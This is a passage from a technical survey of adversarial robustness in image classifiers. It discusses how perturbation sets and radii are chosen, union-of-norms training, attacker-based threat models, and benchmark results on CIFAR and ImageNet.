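Singla and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide two-layer convolutional network learns this same linear rule, and a real trained network was about as fragile. The fragility comes from the particular rule learned, not from shift invariance itself. For example, a classifier could add the brightest and darkest values in the picture and answer "white dot" if the total is positive. It would work wherever the dot appeared, and an attacker would need a change of about 0.71 to fool it at any picture size.

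Their best-controlled test on real data varied only the padding around MNIST digits. Without padding, the network was equivalent to a fully connected one, which has no built-in shift invariance. More padding made it more invariant, raising the share of answers that stayed the same after a random shift from 18% to 98%. The more invariant networks were less accurate under attack.

Comparisons between standard architectures also suggest that robustness to shifts may weaken adversarial robustness. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet, an older convolutional network, gave consistent answers under shifts only 35% of the time, compared with more than 75% for several ResNets. AlexNet had lower clean accuracy but lost accuracy more slowly as adversarial attacks grew stronger. This evidence is less conclusive because the architectures differ in many other ways and the attacks used only ten steps of PGD.

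Shift invariance increased robustness in one artificial task but reduced it in a variant. When the classes consisted of waves of different frequencies, fooling a convolutional network took an average change of 0.272, compared with 0.129 for a fully connected one. With random patterns instead of waves, it took 0.033 for the convolutional network and 0.113 for the fully connected one. Shifting a wave only produces another mixture of the same sine and cosine, whereas shifting a random pattern produces many new patterns that can lie close to the other class. Whether invariance reduces robustness therefore depends on how close the shifted pictures are to the other class.

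Exact invariance also protects against fewer kinds of change than one might expect. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) examined AF-XCiT, a transformer built to be invariant to cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one edge return at the opposite edge. The invariance helped mostly against cyclic shifts, and much less against shifts that crop the picture or blend neighbouring pixels, as real camera movements do.

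### Training on a union of sets

A union of perturbation sets contains every picture that belongs to at least one of them. Mathematically, the min-max objective stays the same, with the union as S, but searching a union is harder than searching one ball. The "max" strategy runs a separate attack in each ball and compares only the final results. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combine the attacks at every step instead. Their method, multi steepest descent, works as follows:

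1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current altered picture.
2. Make three candidate pictures. The ℓ∞ candidate moves every value by the same amount, the ℓ2 candidate moves along the gradient, and the ℓ1 candidate changes only the values with the largest gradients.
3. Project each candidate back into its own ball.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest loss and repeat.

The search can thus move from one ball to another. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with radii of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1.

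| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| "Max" | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| "Avg" | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

The combined attack raised union accuracy from 40.6% to 47.0%. On MNIST it reached 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for "max", and networks trained with the combined attack had fewer of the threshold filters that mask gradients. The combined attack was also easier to tune. About 40% of the MNIST training settings Maini and colleagues tried with it gave more than 50% union accuracy, while only 10% of the "max" settings exceeded 40%.

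Later results cast doubt on the size of the CIFAR-10 advantage. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) reports AutoAttack results for the same kind of network at nearly the same radii, with a union accuracy of 43.9% for multi steepest descent and 44.0% for "max". The earlier gap probably came partly from a poorly tuned "max" baseline.

RAMP concentrates on the two balls that conflict most at these radii, ℓ∞ and ℓ1. When a network trained on ℓ∞ received further training on ℓ1 alone, it lost much of its ℓ∞ robustness after a single pass through the data. RAMP therefore attacks each picture in both norms. If the network answers correctly under the ℓ∞ attack, an extra penalty pulls its output under the ℓ1 attack towards that answer. When training from scratch, RAMP also adds parts of an ordinary training update to the adversarial update, choosing those that point in a similar direction, to help preserve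 clean accuracy.

When trained from scratch, RAMP reached 44.6% union accuracy and "max" reached 44.0%, a difference within run-to-run variation. The gains were larger when Jiang and Singh started from networks already robust to ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, with a large network and extra data, union accuracy reached 53.3%, compared with 51.6% for an earlier method that trains on one randomly chosen norm at a time. On ImageNet, it reached 29.1%, compared with 23.4% for the earlier method, but clean accuracy fell from 68.4% to 66.0%.

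Covering more norms needn't lower accuracy much. A ResNet-18 trained only on ℓ∞ at 8/255 had 84.2% clean accuracy and 47.4% under ℓ∞ attack, while the RAMP network, which covers more norms, had 81.2% and 46.0%. But the loss depends on the radii. When Jiang and Singh raised the ℓ2 radius from 0.5 to 1.5, clean accuracy dropped to 74.4% and union accuracy to 37.1%.

The weights given to the different attacks matter too. When Sun and colleagues included a pixel attack of 16/255 in training, weighting the attacks equally reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 56.39%. One setting of their method, which adjusts the weights during training, kept it at 79.69%. That network also scored higher than the equally weighted one under global transformations (67.56% versus 51.36%), but about five points lower under pixel noise.

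Union accuracy has also improved on harder datasets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which sends each input to a suitable mixture of specialised subnetworks, raised it from 15.21% with multi steepest descent to 18.23% on CIFAR-100, and from 35.84% to 39.65% on ImageNet-100.

### Architecture and pre-training

The choice of network can matter as much as the choice of perturbation set. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fine-tuned each of 40 pre-trained networks on six small datasets, using only an ℓ∞ ball of radius 4/255. It measured accuracy on clean images, under attacks in three norms, and under common corruptions such as blur and snow.

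The best network overall was a large ConvNeXt, a convolutional network pretrained on a 22,000-class version of ImageNet and then fine-tuned with TRADES. It averaged about 66% accuracy across all datasets and conditions. On two datasets, the best networks stayed above 80% in every condition, even though training had covered only one norm. When fine-tuning was limited, networks that had already been adversarially trained did best.

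Networks that ranked high in one condition usually ranked high in the others. The average correlation strength was 0.80 across all networks, rising from 0.61 for small ones to 0.85 for large ones. This is consistent with the trade-offs above, because a better network can improve on every test even if changing the perturbation set for a given network can still improve one result and worsen another. The study didn't include training on a union, so it can't show whether better networks also reduce the trade-offs of doing so.

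### What a union leaves out and lets in

A union doesn't include combinations of its members. An attacker might use half the permitted rotation together with half the permitted noise, and the result can lie outside both sets. Tramèr and Boneh tested such mixtures on their "max" networks:

| Dataset and attacks | Accuracy on the union | Accuracy on mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotations with shifts | 83.8 | 62.6 |
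| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotations with shifts | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1 | 58.0 |

Mixing two norms adds little to an attack, and provably nothing against a linear classifier. If full ℓ∞ noise lowers the score by 0.16 and a full ℓ1 change lowers it by 0.12, half of each lowers it by at most 0.14. The effects of rotations don't add up this way, and Tramèr and Boneh prove that combining rotations with noise can be stronger than either alone, even against a linear classifier. A designer could add the mixtures to the set, but a larger set may also contain more pictures whose true label has changed.

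A union of perturbation sets contains every label-changing input that any one of the sets contains. Suppose a two-pixel input is labeled A when its left pixel is brighter and B when its right pixel is brighter. Around the input (0.6, 0.4), an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.08 contains only inputs labeled A. An ℓ1 ball of radius 0.25 also contains (0.49, 0.51), which is labeled B, so the union of the two balls contains it too. Choosing the ℓ∞ radius carefully therefore doesn't keep label changes out of the union if the ℓ1 radius is too large.

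The unions used in these experiments include sets where people have found pictures whose true label has changed. The MNIST union contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3, within which one person redrew about a quarter of the digits as different ones. The CIFAR-10 union in *RAMP* contains the ball of radius 8/255, where Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacked photographs clearly showed a new class. Union accuracy counts the original label as correct for all these pictures. During training, the search for the worst case also tends to select such pictures, with the wrong label attached, because a classifier that agrees with people has a high loss on them.

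## Should the set be drawn from what an attacker can do?

A designer who can't cover every kind of change has to choose which kinds to cover. For security, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that this choice should depend on what an attacker wants, knows and can do. They found more than fifty defence papers that shared one set of rules, in which the attacker receives a random test input and may change it within a norm ball. They knew of no work that had used these rules to secure a real system.

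Their alternative starts with questions about the attacker. Does any error suffice, or only a particular one? Can the attacker inspect the network, or only submit inputs and see the answers? Does the defender get to respond to an attack, or must the defence anticipate it? Most important for the perturbation set is what the attacker may submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
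| A given input with changes nobody can notice | No convincing example found |
| A given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirated broadcast that must get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that seems ordinary to people | An advert containing a hidden command for a voice assistant |
| Any input that carries certain content | Spam, or malware that must still run |
| Anything at all | A face shown to a stolen phone to unlock it |

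A perturbation set needs an original input, but a spammer or phone thief can build the input from scratch. Even when an original exists, the attacker seldom has to hide the changes. Defence papers often mention an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car, but Gilmer and colleagues argue that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every classifier.

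An attacker can also change nothing and submit ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training usually makes this easier. In Hou and Liu's CIFAR-10 experiments, training at 8/255 roughly tripled the error on unmodified pictures, and so the attacker's chance of success with each one. Whether the added robustness is worth the extra errors depends on how common norm-ball attacks are. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defended network beats an undefended one overall only if norm-ball attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time.

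### A pirated broadcast and a spam filter

Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match may want to evade a program that recognises copyrighted video. The viewers are on the attacker's side and will accept cropping, a thick border or a recording filmed off a television screen. A black border changes a pixel with a brightness of 0.8 by 0.8, about 25 times the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Increasing the radius to 0.8 wouldn't help, because the ball around every image would then contain the same uniform grey picture. A better set would contain crops, borders and the distortions of refilming, up to the point where people would stop watching.

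Gilmer and colleagues tried a similar attack on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. They changed only background pixels more than two pixels away from any bright part of the digit. The digit stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also worked, after a median of six attempts, and required no knowledge of the network's weights. A larger radius would not help here either, because the background changes were so large that a norm ball big enough to contain them would also contain other digits.

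A norm ball is more suitable for some spam filters. Gilmer and colleagues exempt earlier work on spam from their criticism because it gave a realistic reason for limiting the attacker in ℓ0. Suppose a filter gives the word "pills" a weight of 2, "cheap" 1.5, "offer" 1 and "click" 0.5, and blocks any message with a total above 2.5. A message with all four words scores 5. Misspelling a word hides it from the filter and counts as one change in ℓ0, however strange the new spelling. Each misspelling also makes the advert harder to read, so the number of changes is a reasonable measure of how much the attack harms the spammer's own advert. One misspelling lowers the score to 3 at best, which is still blocked. Two can lower it to 1.5, which gets through. If customers will tolerate two misspellings but not three, the radius should be 2.

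The set should still contain only misspellings. Replacing "pills" with "flights" is also a single change, but it might turn the message into a legitimate offer that the filter should let through. Leaving such changes out doesn't weaken the defense, because a spammer who made them would no longer be advertising pills. Considering the attacker's goal therefore helps the designer keep label-changing inputs out of the set. It isn't enough to consider only what the attacker can do, since anyone who can add noise to an image of a 3 can also redraw it as a 5.

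### Norm balls as a test

Norm balls can be worth studying for reasons unrelated to security. If a change is too small to alter the true label, a good classifier should ignore it, whether or not any attacker would make it. The ball then gives researchers many new test inputs whose labels are known without human labelling. Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended norm balls as an easily evaluated toy problem and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder ones. Goodfellow, who is also one of Gilmer's co-authors, adds in a footnote that work on small changes can be useful basic research if it reveals something fundamental about deep networks.

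The right radius depends on which of these purposes the ball serves. For a test, the radius has to be smaller than the label-change distance of practically every input, but it needn't match what an attacker can do. To learn better representations, the designer can try several radii and keep the one that gives the best results on tasks outside the ball. For security, the radius should come from the attacker's limits, such as the number of misspellings a customer will accept.

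Gilmer and colleagues observe that the best defences simply train on the norm ball, and that their robustness does not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack, as researchers had hoped it would. They recommend testing classifiers on content-preserving changes that the designers did not use in training.

### Attackers who change their methods

A set based on known attacks can quickly go out of date. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of online advertisers, who have altered the pixels of their adverts to defeat ad blockers trained on the previous generation of adverts. The paper introduced the ImageNet-UA benchmark, which tests models on six attacks that designers are asked not to train on: ℓ1 changes, elastic deformation, changes to JPEG coefficients, fog, snow, and Gabor noise, a pattern of overlapping stripes. Each attack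 searches for its most damaging version, such as the worst arrangement of fog.

The score for each attack is the sum of a network's accuracies at six attack strengths, as a percentage of the sum of the best accuracies achieved by adversarial training against that attack. A score of 100 means that the network does as well as networks trained specifically against the attack. The table shows results for ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes.

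| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ attacks | Average score on the six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 1/255 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, about 9.4 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training on norm balls helps against attacks held out of training. But raising the ℓ∞ radius from 4/255 to 16/255 improves the ℓ∞ score by 17 points and lowers the held-out score by nearly 5 points, so someone who tested only ℓ∞ attacks would mistake the change for progress. Kang and colleagues suggest that the networks fit ℓ∞ changes too closely. Label changes inside the larger balls may also contribute, since Addepalli and colleagues saw CIFAR-10 images start to change class at 16/255. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together took twice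 the compute of ℓ2 training and raised the best held-out score only from 50.7 to 50.9.

In October 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) revised the paper and expanded the collection to nineteen attacks, eight of which form the main test. The added attacks include wood-grain patterns, pixelation and overlaid coloured polygons. A model's score is now its average accuracy under the eight main attacks. On the full ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 1.6%, one adversarially trained in ℓ∞ at a radius of 8/255 scores 10.0%, and one adversarially trained in ℓ2 at a radius of 5 scores 13.9%.

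DINOv2, a large network pre-trained on unlabeled pictures and never adversarially trained, has the highest score, 27.7%. An adversarially trained vision transformer scored 25.8%. DINOv2's score may be too high, because the benchmark's attacks use PGD and may miss many of its failures. DINOv2 was right 15.3% of the time under an ordinary ℓ∞ PGD attack at 4/255, but stronger attacks from AutoAttack reduced this to 0.0%.

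On CIFAR-10, combining ℓ∞ training at 4/255 with the data augmentation method PixMix also raised the score from 37.3% to 45.1% and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%.

Kaufmann and colleagues also checked whether people could still classify the altered pictures, which few benchmarks do. Four people labelled each picture, and their majority answer was right for 91.2% of attacked pictures and 95.4% of clean ones. Accuracy was lowest for "Glitch", which greys a picture and shifts its colours in horizontal bars. People classified 80.2% of those pictures correctly and marked 16% as corrupted or ambiguous. Most attacked pictures therefore kept their labels, but the attacks were designed to fool a network. Someone trying to change the true label, as Tramèr and colleagues did with digits, might succeed more often within the same sets.

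A network's average accuracy across attacks can be much higher than its accuracy against an attacker who is free to choose the method. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested CIFAR-10 networks on twelve attacks, including the eight from ImageNet-UA. A network trained on ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 averaged 48.7% accuracy, but only 1.3% against the worst attack for each picture. A network trained on ℓ2 attacks had a worst-case accuracy of 0.1%. The highest worst-case accuracy, 8.4%, came from adding a penalty for changes in the network's logits under random noise, but the penalty also lowered clean accuracy from 85.5% to 78.0%.

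Given results like these, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that no single network is likely to resist every future attack. They propose that a defence also specify how to update the network quickly when a new attack appears, without losing robustness to earlier attacks or accuracy on clean inputs.

The 2025 study shows why that is difficult. A network trained in ℓ2 had 69.7% accuracy under ℓ2 attack but only 2.1% under an attack that warps the picture. Further training on warped pictures raised accuracy under warping to 54.5% but cut accuracy under ℓ2 attack to 45.5%. Dai and colleagues then added a penalty on the distance between the logits for a clean picture and for its attacked version, in both the original training and the update. The updated network had 62.2% accuracy under ℓ2 attack and 61.5% under warping. After updates for two more attacks, a network trained with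 this penalty had 34.9% accuracy under the worst of all four. Training from scratch on all four reached 37.4% but took more than twice as long.

The penalty could also make a network more over-invariant, and robust accuracy wouldn't show it. The penalty discourages any change in the logits within the set, even when a perturbation changes the true label.

### How designers choose a radius

Most designers use the customary radius for their dataset, which makes results comparable but doesn't tie the radius to any attacker. Others allow only changes that people can't notice, since these presumably don't change the true label. But this limit rules out the border around the boxing match, which everyone notices but which changes nothing important. Whether people notice a change also depends on how long they look and whether they are searching for differences.

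Kang and colleagues increased the strength of each attack until it either reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to below 25% or produced pictures that confused people. Only the check for confusion takes the true label into account.

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) rely on attack success alone in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no tests on its features, and a random forest combines the answers of many trees. As far as they know, earlier researchers had chosen the radii for such models arbitrarily. Their procedure is automatic:

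1. Train an ordinary random forest on the dataset.
2. Pick a trial radius and work out on which test inputs an attacker could change the forest's answer.
3. Calculate the success rate, η(ε) = 1 − (robust accuracy at ε)/(clean accuracy).
4. Adjust the radius and repeat until the success rate is about 10%.

They aim for a low success rate partly because detectors are likely to notice large changes. The resulting ℓ∞ radii range from 0.00015 for a payment fraud dataset to 0.06 for a credit risk dataset. They use each radius for testing and for tuning the defences, but choose the training radius separately.

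This radius depends heavily on the forest. On the larger or more complex datasets, deeper trees tended to give smaller radii, even though the data and the true labels were the same. The success rate at a given radius also varies from one forest to another. Gerlach and colleagues later tuned ordinary forests for both accuracy and robustness. The median accuracies of those forests imply success rates at the chosen radii of about 1% on census data and 87% on the fraud data, compared with the intended 10%.

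The procedure can't show whether perturbations preserve the correct labels, because it doesn't use the oracle. In the two-pixel example, an ℓ∞ attacker can change the classifier's answer for (0.6, 0.4) once the radius passes 0.10. Whether the new answer is a mistake depends on the oracle, but the attacker's success rate and the radius the procedure would choose are the same either way.

A very fragile classifier yields a tiny radius, even if much larger changes would leave the true labels intact. An over-invariant classifier yields a large radius because its predictions rarely change, and training at that radius would reinforce the over-invariance. Even a perfect classifier would give the wrong radius. Its predictions change only when the true label does, so every successful "attack" on it is a label change. With a target of 10%, the chosen radius would be the one at which one input in ten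 has a label-changing perturbation inside its ball.

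## Should every input be held to the same radius?

Even if perturbations within a given radius can change the true label of one input in ten, that radius may be much too small for the other nine. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, with true label A below 5 and B above it. The training examples are an A at 1, an A at 4.8, a B at 5.2 and a B at 9. At a radius of 1, the perturbation sets around 4.8 and 5.2 overlap between 4.2 and 5.8, so the classifier is trained to give both labels to every input in the overlap. Reducing the radius to 0.2 removes the conflict, but the set around 1 then ends at 1.2. A classifier could label 1.5 as B without penalty, although the true label doesn't change until 5.

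Photographs also differ in how much they can change before they show another class. Addepalli and colleagues found that low-contrast pictures started to do so at fairly small ℓ∞ radii, while high-contrast pictures still showed the original class at larger ones. Hou and Liu's threat-conditional network doesn't address this difference, because its radius setting describes the attack and not the picture.

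### Taking the radius from an ideal classifier

*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* proposes to require a constant answer only where an ideal classifier's answer is constant. The ideal classifier gives each input that can occur its most likely label. It gives any other input the label of the nearest input that can occur. Write h* for this classifier, h for the one under test, and B(h, x) for the largest ball around x in which h gives a single answer. The adaptive robust loss for an example (x, y) is 1 if

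h(x) ≠ y, or B(h*, x) is not contained in B(h, x)

and 0 otherwise. In the example above, the ideal classifier switches from A to B at 5. The loss therefore requires a constant answer within 4 of the input 1, but only within 0.2 of the input 4.8. The ideal classifier always meets the second condition, so its adaptive robust loss equals its ordinary error and robustness costs it no accuracy.

The paper also proves that if at most 2% of inputs lie within the radius of the ideal classifier's boundary, the most robust classifier at that radius is at most two percentage points less accurate than the ideal one. A slightly larger radius can remove this guarantee. Suppose half the data sit at 4.8 and half at 5.2, and the radius is 0.21. No classifier can be robust on both halves, so one that always answers A is as robust as any, but it is wrong on half the data.

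Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, use the same ideal classifier but define the perturbation set differently. They call the classifier the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier, where "Bayes" is the usual name for the most accurate classifier possible. For an input whose most likely label is A, the perturbation set contains every point that is closer to this input than to any input for which B is at least as likely. The set around 1 then ends at 3.1, halfway to the B at 5.2, but has no limit in the other direction. Such a set can extend much further away from the other class than towards it, unlike a ball, which extends equally far in every direction.

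Their theorems give two guarantees:

- The ideal classifier is as accurate on the worst point of each set as the best possible classifier is on unmodified inputs.
- No equally accurate classifier can be robust on a strictly larger set around every input, although it may do better around some of them.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also show that some simple methods approach this ideal as the training set grows. One is nearest-neighbour classification, in which the k closest training examples vote on the label. For ordinary accuracy, k must grow without limit while its share of the n training examples shrinks to zero. To approach the ideal classifier's robustness as well, k must grow faster than the logarithm of n, because the vote has to be right throughout each set, not just at typical inputs. Kernel classifiers, which give closer examples more weight, also converge under certain conditions.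 Some histogram classifiers, which divide the input space into cells, reach the best accuracy but not the ideal robustness. The theorems don't cover deep networks.

### The ideal classifier is unknown

Nobody can compute the adaptive robust loss for a real task, since that would require the ideal classifier. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* therefore suggests a substitute that needs only the training data. Each example gets a radius of c times its distance to the nearest example with a different label. If c is at most one half, the balls around examples with different labels never overlap.

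| Training example | Label | Distance to the true boundary | Radius with c = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | 2.1 |
| 4.8 | A | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5.2 | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 9 | B | 4 | 2.1 |

Training can then use random points from each ball as extra examples. The paper proves that with c = ½ and enough data, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest point can reach any desired accuracy, provided each input has only one possible label. However, the number of examples used in the proof grows at least as fast as 3^d, where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is more than 10^1,400 examples.

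The rule works in the table because the true boundary happens to lie halfway between the closest examples. On CIFAR-10, the same rule would give every picture a radius of at least 27/255, although some pictures change class within 8/255. A smaller c would help, but we can't tell from the training data how small it should be.

Even if the ideal classifier were known perfectly, its labels might differ from the oracle's. In the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, the ideal classifier relies on the weak features, so the adaptive robust loss doesn't require a model's prediction to stay the same when an attack reverses them. Addepalli and colleagues, who analyse the same problem, count that attack as label-preserving. Someone has to decide which features matter before either definition can be used to choose the size of a perturbation set.

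### Adjusting the radius during training

Practical methods often use the network's own decision boundary to set the radius instead. Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training adapts the attack radius to each example, aiming to increase the example's distance from the boundary. Wang and Liu (2025) say in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* that MMA therefore uses smaller perturbations for hard examples. Customized Adversarial Training, by Cheng and colleagues, adapts both the radius and the training label to each example.

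In procedures such as that of Gerlach and colleagues, the radii depend on the network rather than the oracle, so an over-invariant network can get radii that are too large.

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli instead keep one radius but try to stop the boundary from moving too far out. Their method, helper-based adversarial training, adds a term to TRADES. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) gives the formula for the extra training inputs, called helper examples:

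x_helper = x + 2(x_attacked − x)

A helper example therefore lies twice as far from the original as the attacked input, in the same direction. A second network, trained only on unmodified pictures, provides its label. Suppose the original is an A at 3 on a line, the attack moves it to 4, and the helper example is at 5. The main network is trained to answer A at 4. If the second network labels the helper example B, the boundary has to fall between 4 and 5. Without the helper example, the boundary could move much further out. But the second network is itself easy to fool, so its label for a helper example may be wrong.

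*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) supports the diagnosis behind this method. It reports that adversarial training makes margins too large in the directions that attacks use, and that this partly explains the loss of accuracy. Its remedy uses a teacher model to keep the margins moderate.

*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye et al., 2026) collects results for these methods using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Ordinary PGD training has 56.56% clean accuracy and 25.02% accuracy under AutoAttack. MMA raises clean accuracy to 60.60% but lowers accuracy under attack to 18.40%. Helper examples give a better balance, with 59.19% and 23.75%. The figures come from different papers, so small differences mean little. The test also uses the same radius for every picture, which puts MMA at a disadvantage. If MMA correctly gave a picture a smaller radius because its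 true label changes nearby, the test would still count predicting the new label as an error.

### Treating label-changing pictures differently

Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, the method of Addepalli and colleagues, uses a ball of the same radius around every picture but doesn't require the original label everywhere in it. They divide the ball into a label-preserving part and a label-changing part. Ideally, a network would keep its answer in the label-preserving part and give the label people would give in the label-changing part, with no requirement for pictures that people can't label. Asking people to label attacked pictures during training would be too expensive, so they use two attacks, one designed to produce pictures that keep their original label and the other to produce pictures whose label changes.

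For label-changing pictures, they run an ordinary PGD attack on the network in training, at a radius at least as large as the maximum training radius. Large attacks on a robust network tend to produce pictures that resemble another class. For label-preserving pictures, the attack maximises

L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ × LPIPS(x, x + δ)

where LPIPS is the learned measure of how different two pictures look. The attack must therefore raise the loss without changing the picture's appearance much. They recommend the smallest λ that makes most attacked pictures keep their class. The usual LPIPS network couldn't separate the two kinds of picture, so they compute LPIPS from a running average of the network in training.

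On CIFAR-10, with a maximum radius of 16/255, training goes as follows:

1. For the first quarter of training, keep attacks within 4/255. Then raise the limit steadily, reaching 16/255 at the end.
2. While the limit is below 12/255, pull the network's output on each attacked picture towards its output on the original.
3. Above 12/255, alternate between the two kinds of picture. For label-preserving pictures, the target is still the output on the original.
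4. For label-changing pictures, run the larger attack, record the network's output there, and shrink the change to fit the current limit. Then train the output on the shrunken version towards a mixture:

target = α × f(x) + (1 − α) × f(x + δ_ref)

Here f gives the network's class probabilities, δ_ref is the larger change, and α is a weight between 0 and 1 that increases during training. Suppose that for a picture of a frog, the network gives 90% to "frog" and 10% to "deer", and the larger attack changes this to 30% and 70%. With α = 0.8, the target is 78% "frog" and 22% "deer". The answer stays "frog", but the network may become less certain as the picture starts to look like a deer.

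The table compares this method with AWP, the strongest earlier method tested, which also perturbs the network's weights during training. The black-box column combines two attacks that don't use gradients. Addepalli and colleagues prefer these attacks at 16/255 because they tend not to change the picture's class.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 8/255 | Black-box attacks at 16/255 | Gradient attack at 16/255 |
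|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, AWP | 80.47 | 49.87 | 27.20 | 19.66 |
| ResNet-18, Oracle-Aligned | 80.24 | 50.88 | 29.56 | 22.73 |
| WideResNet-34-10, AWP | 85.36 | 56.17 | 30.87 | 23.74 |
| WideResNet-34-10, Oracle-Aligned | 85.32 | 58.04 | 35.31 | 26.93 |

The method improves on AWP's accuracy under every attack while barely changing clean accuracy. The gains are larger on high-contrast pictures, where label changes are rarer. Compared with plain PGD training at 16/255, the ResNet-18 gains 15 points of clean accuracy but loses four under the gradient attack at that radius. Some of that loss may come from pictures that no longer show their original class, for which a changed answer is correct.

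Most of the 15-point gain in clean accuracy, however, must come from parts of the recipe other than the separate treatment of label-changing pictures, including the gradual increase in radius and the weight perturbation. When Addepalli and colleagues removed both the mixed target and the LPIPS term, clean accuracy was still 77.16%, about 12 points above plain PGD training. Restoring both raised clean accuracy by three points and accuracy under a gradient attack at 8/255 by about one, but lowered accuracy under the gradient attack at 16/255 by two.

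The method's main weakness is that it uses the network's prediction in place of the oracle's. If the larger attack has turned a picture into a deer but the network still predicts "frog", both parts of the mixture favour "frog", and training reinforces the invariance error. If a meaningless pattern makes the network predict "deer", the mixture partly rewards that mistake. PGD also searches for changes that affect the network's output, so it is unlikely to find changes to which the network is wrongly invariant. The LPIPS term may miss the same changes, because it uses a weight-averaged copy of the same network. Oracle-Aligned training can therefore preserve a correct response to a change of class, but it has no independent way to teach one that the network lacks.

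### Examples near the boundary

Researchers disagree about how to treat the examples closest to a network's decision boundary. MMA and helper-based training relax the robustness requirement for them, while GAIRAT and MAIL give them more weight. Wang and Liu examined the question in August 2025 by measuring how much an attack changes a network's logits. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network tested with random noise, the logits changed more on pictures that the noise caused it to misclassify. In a PGD-trained network under attack, the logits changed less on the pictures it misclassified than on those it classified correctly.

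Wang and Liu conclude that adversarial training learns hard examples too thoroughly, teaching the network to treat useful information as noise. A simpler possible explanation is that the closer a picture is to the decision boundary, the smaller the change in its logits needed to misclassify it. The measurement would then show where the boundary lies, but not that too much training put it there.

Their remedy is a penalty that makes the logits change in proportion to the perturbation. If a perturbation changes a logit by 2, the same perturbation scaled down by half should change it by 1. The network still has to give the original label throughout the perturbation set, so the penalty doesn't remove invariance errors inside the set.

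In April 2026, Wang and colleagues varied the training radius between pictures. They called a CIFAR-10 picture a boundary example if the network classified it correctly but an attack of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual radius, could fool it. Reducing the training perturbation for these pictures to 0.8/255 or to zero hardly affected robustness, and a suitable reduced perturbation improved clean accuracy. Reducing it for all the other pictures greatly weakened robustness. Their method, RAAT, therefore uses a smaller radius for boundary examples. It also adds a penalty that encourages the network's output to vary smoothly between attacked versions of a picture.

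The next table gives results for ResNet-18 under AutoAttack at the usual radius. Consistency training, an earlier method, encourages the model to give similar outputs when two randomly altered versions of the same picture are attacked.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.92 | 46.74 | 56.56 | 25.02 |
| PGD with Wang and Liu's penalty | 83.20 | 48.00 | 58.22 | 24.88 |
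| Consistency training | 83.42 | 47.72 | 58.53 | 25.39 |
| RAAT | 83.69 | 47.94 | 58.53 | 25.65 |

Both new methods improve on PGD in most columns, but RAAT's lead over consistency training is about as large as the variation between runs. The gains are unlikely to come from avoiding label changes, because a change of 0.8/255 is far too small to turn one object into another. Boundary examples are therefore hard for the network but not necessarily ambiguous to people.

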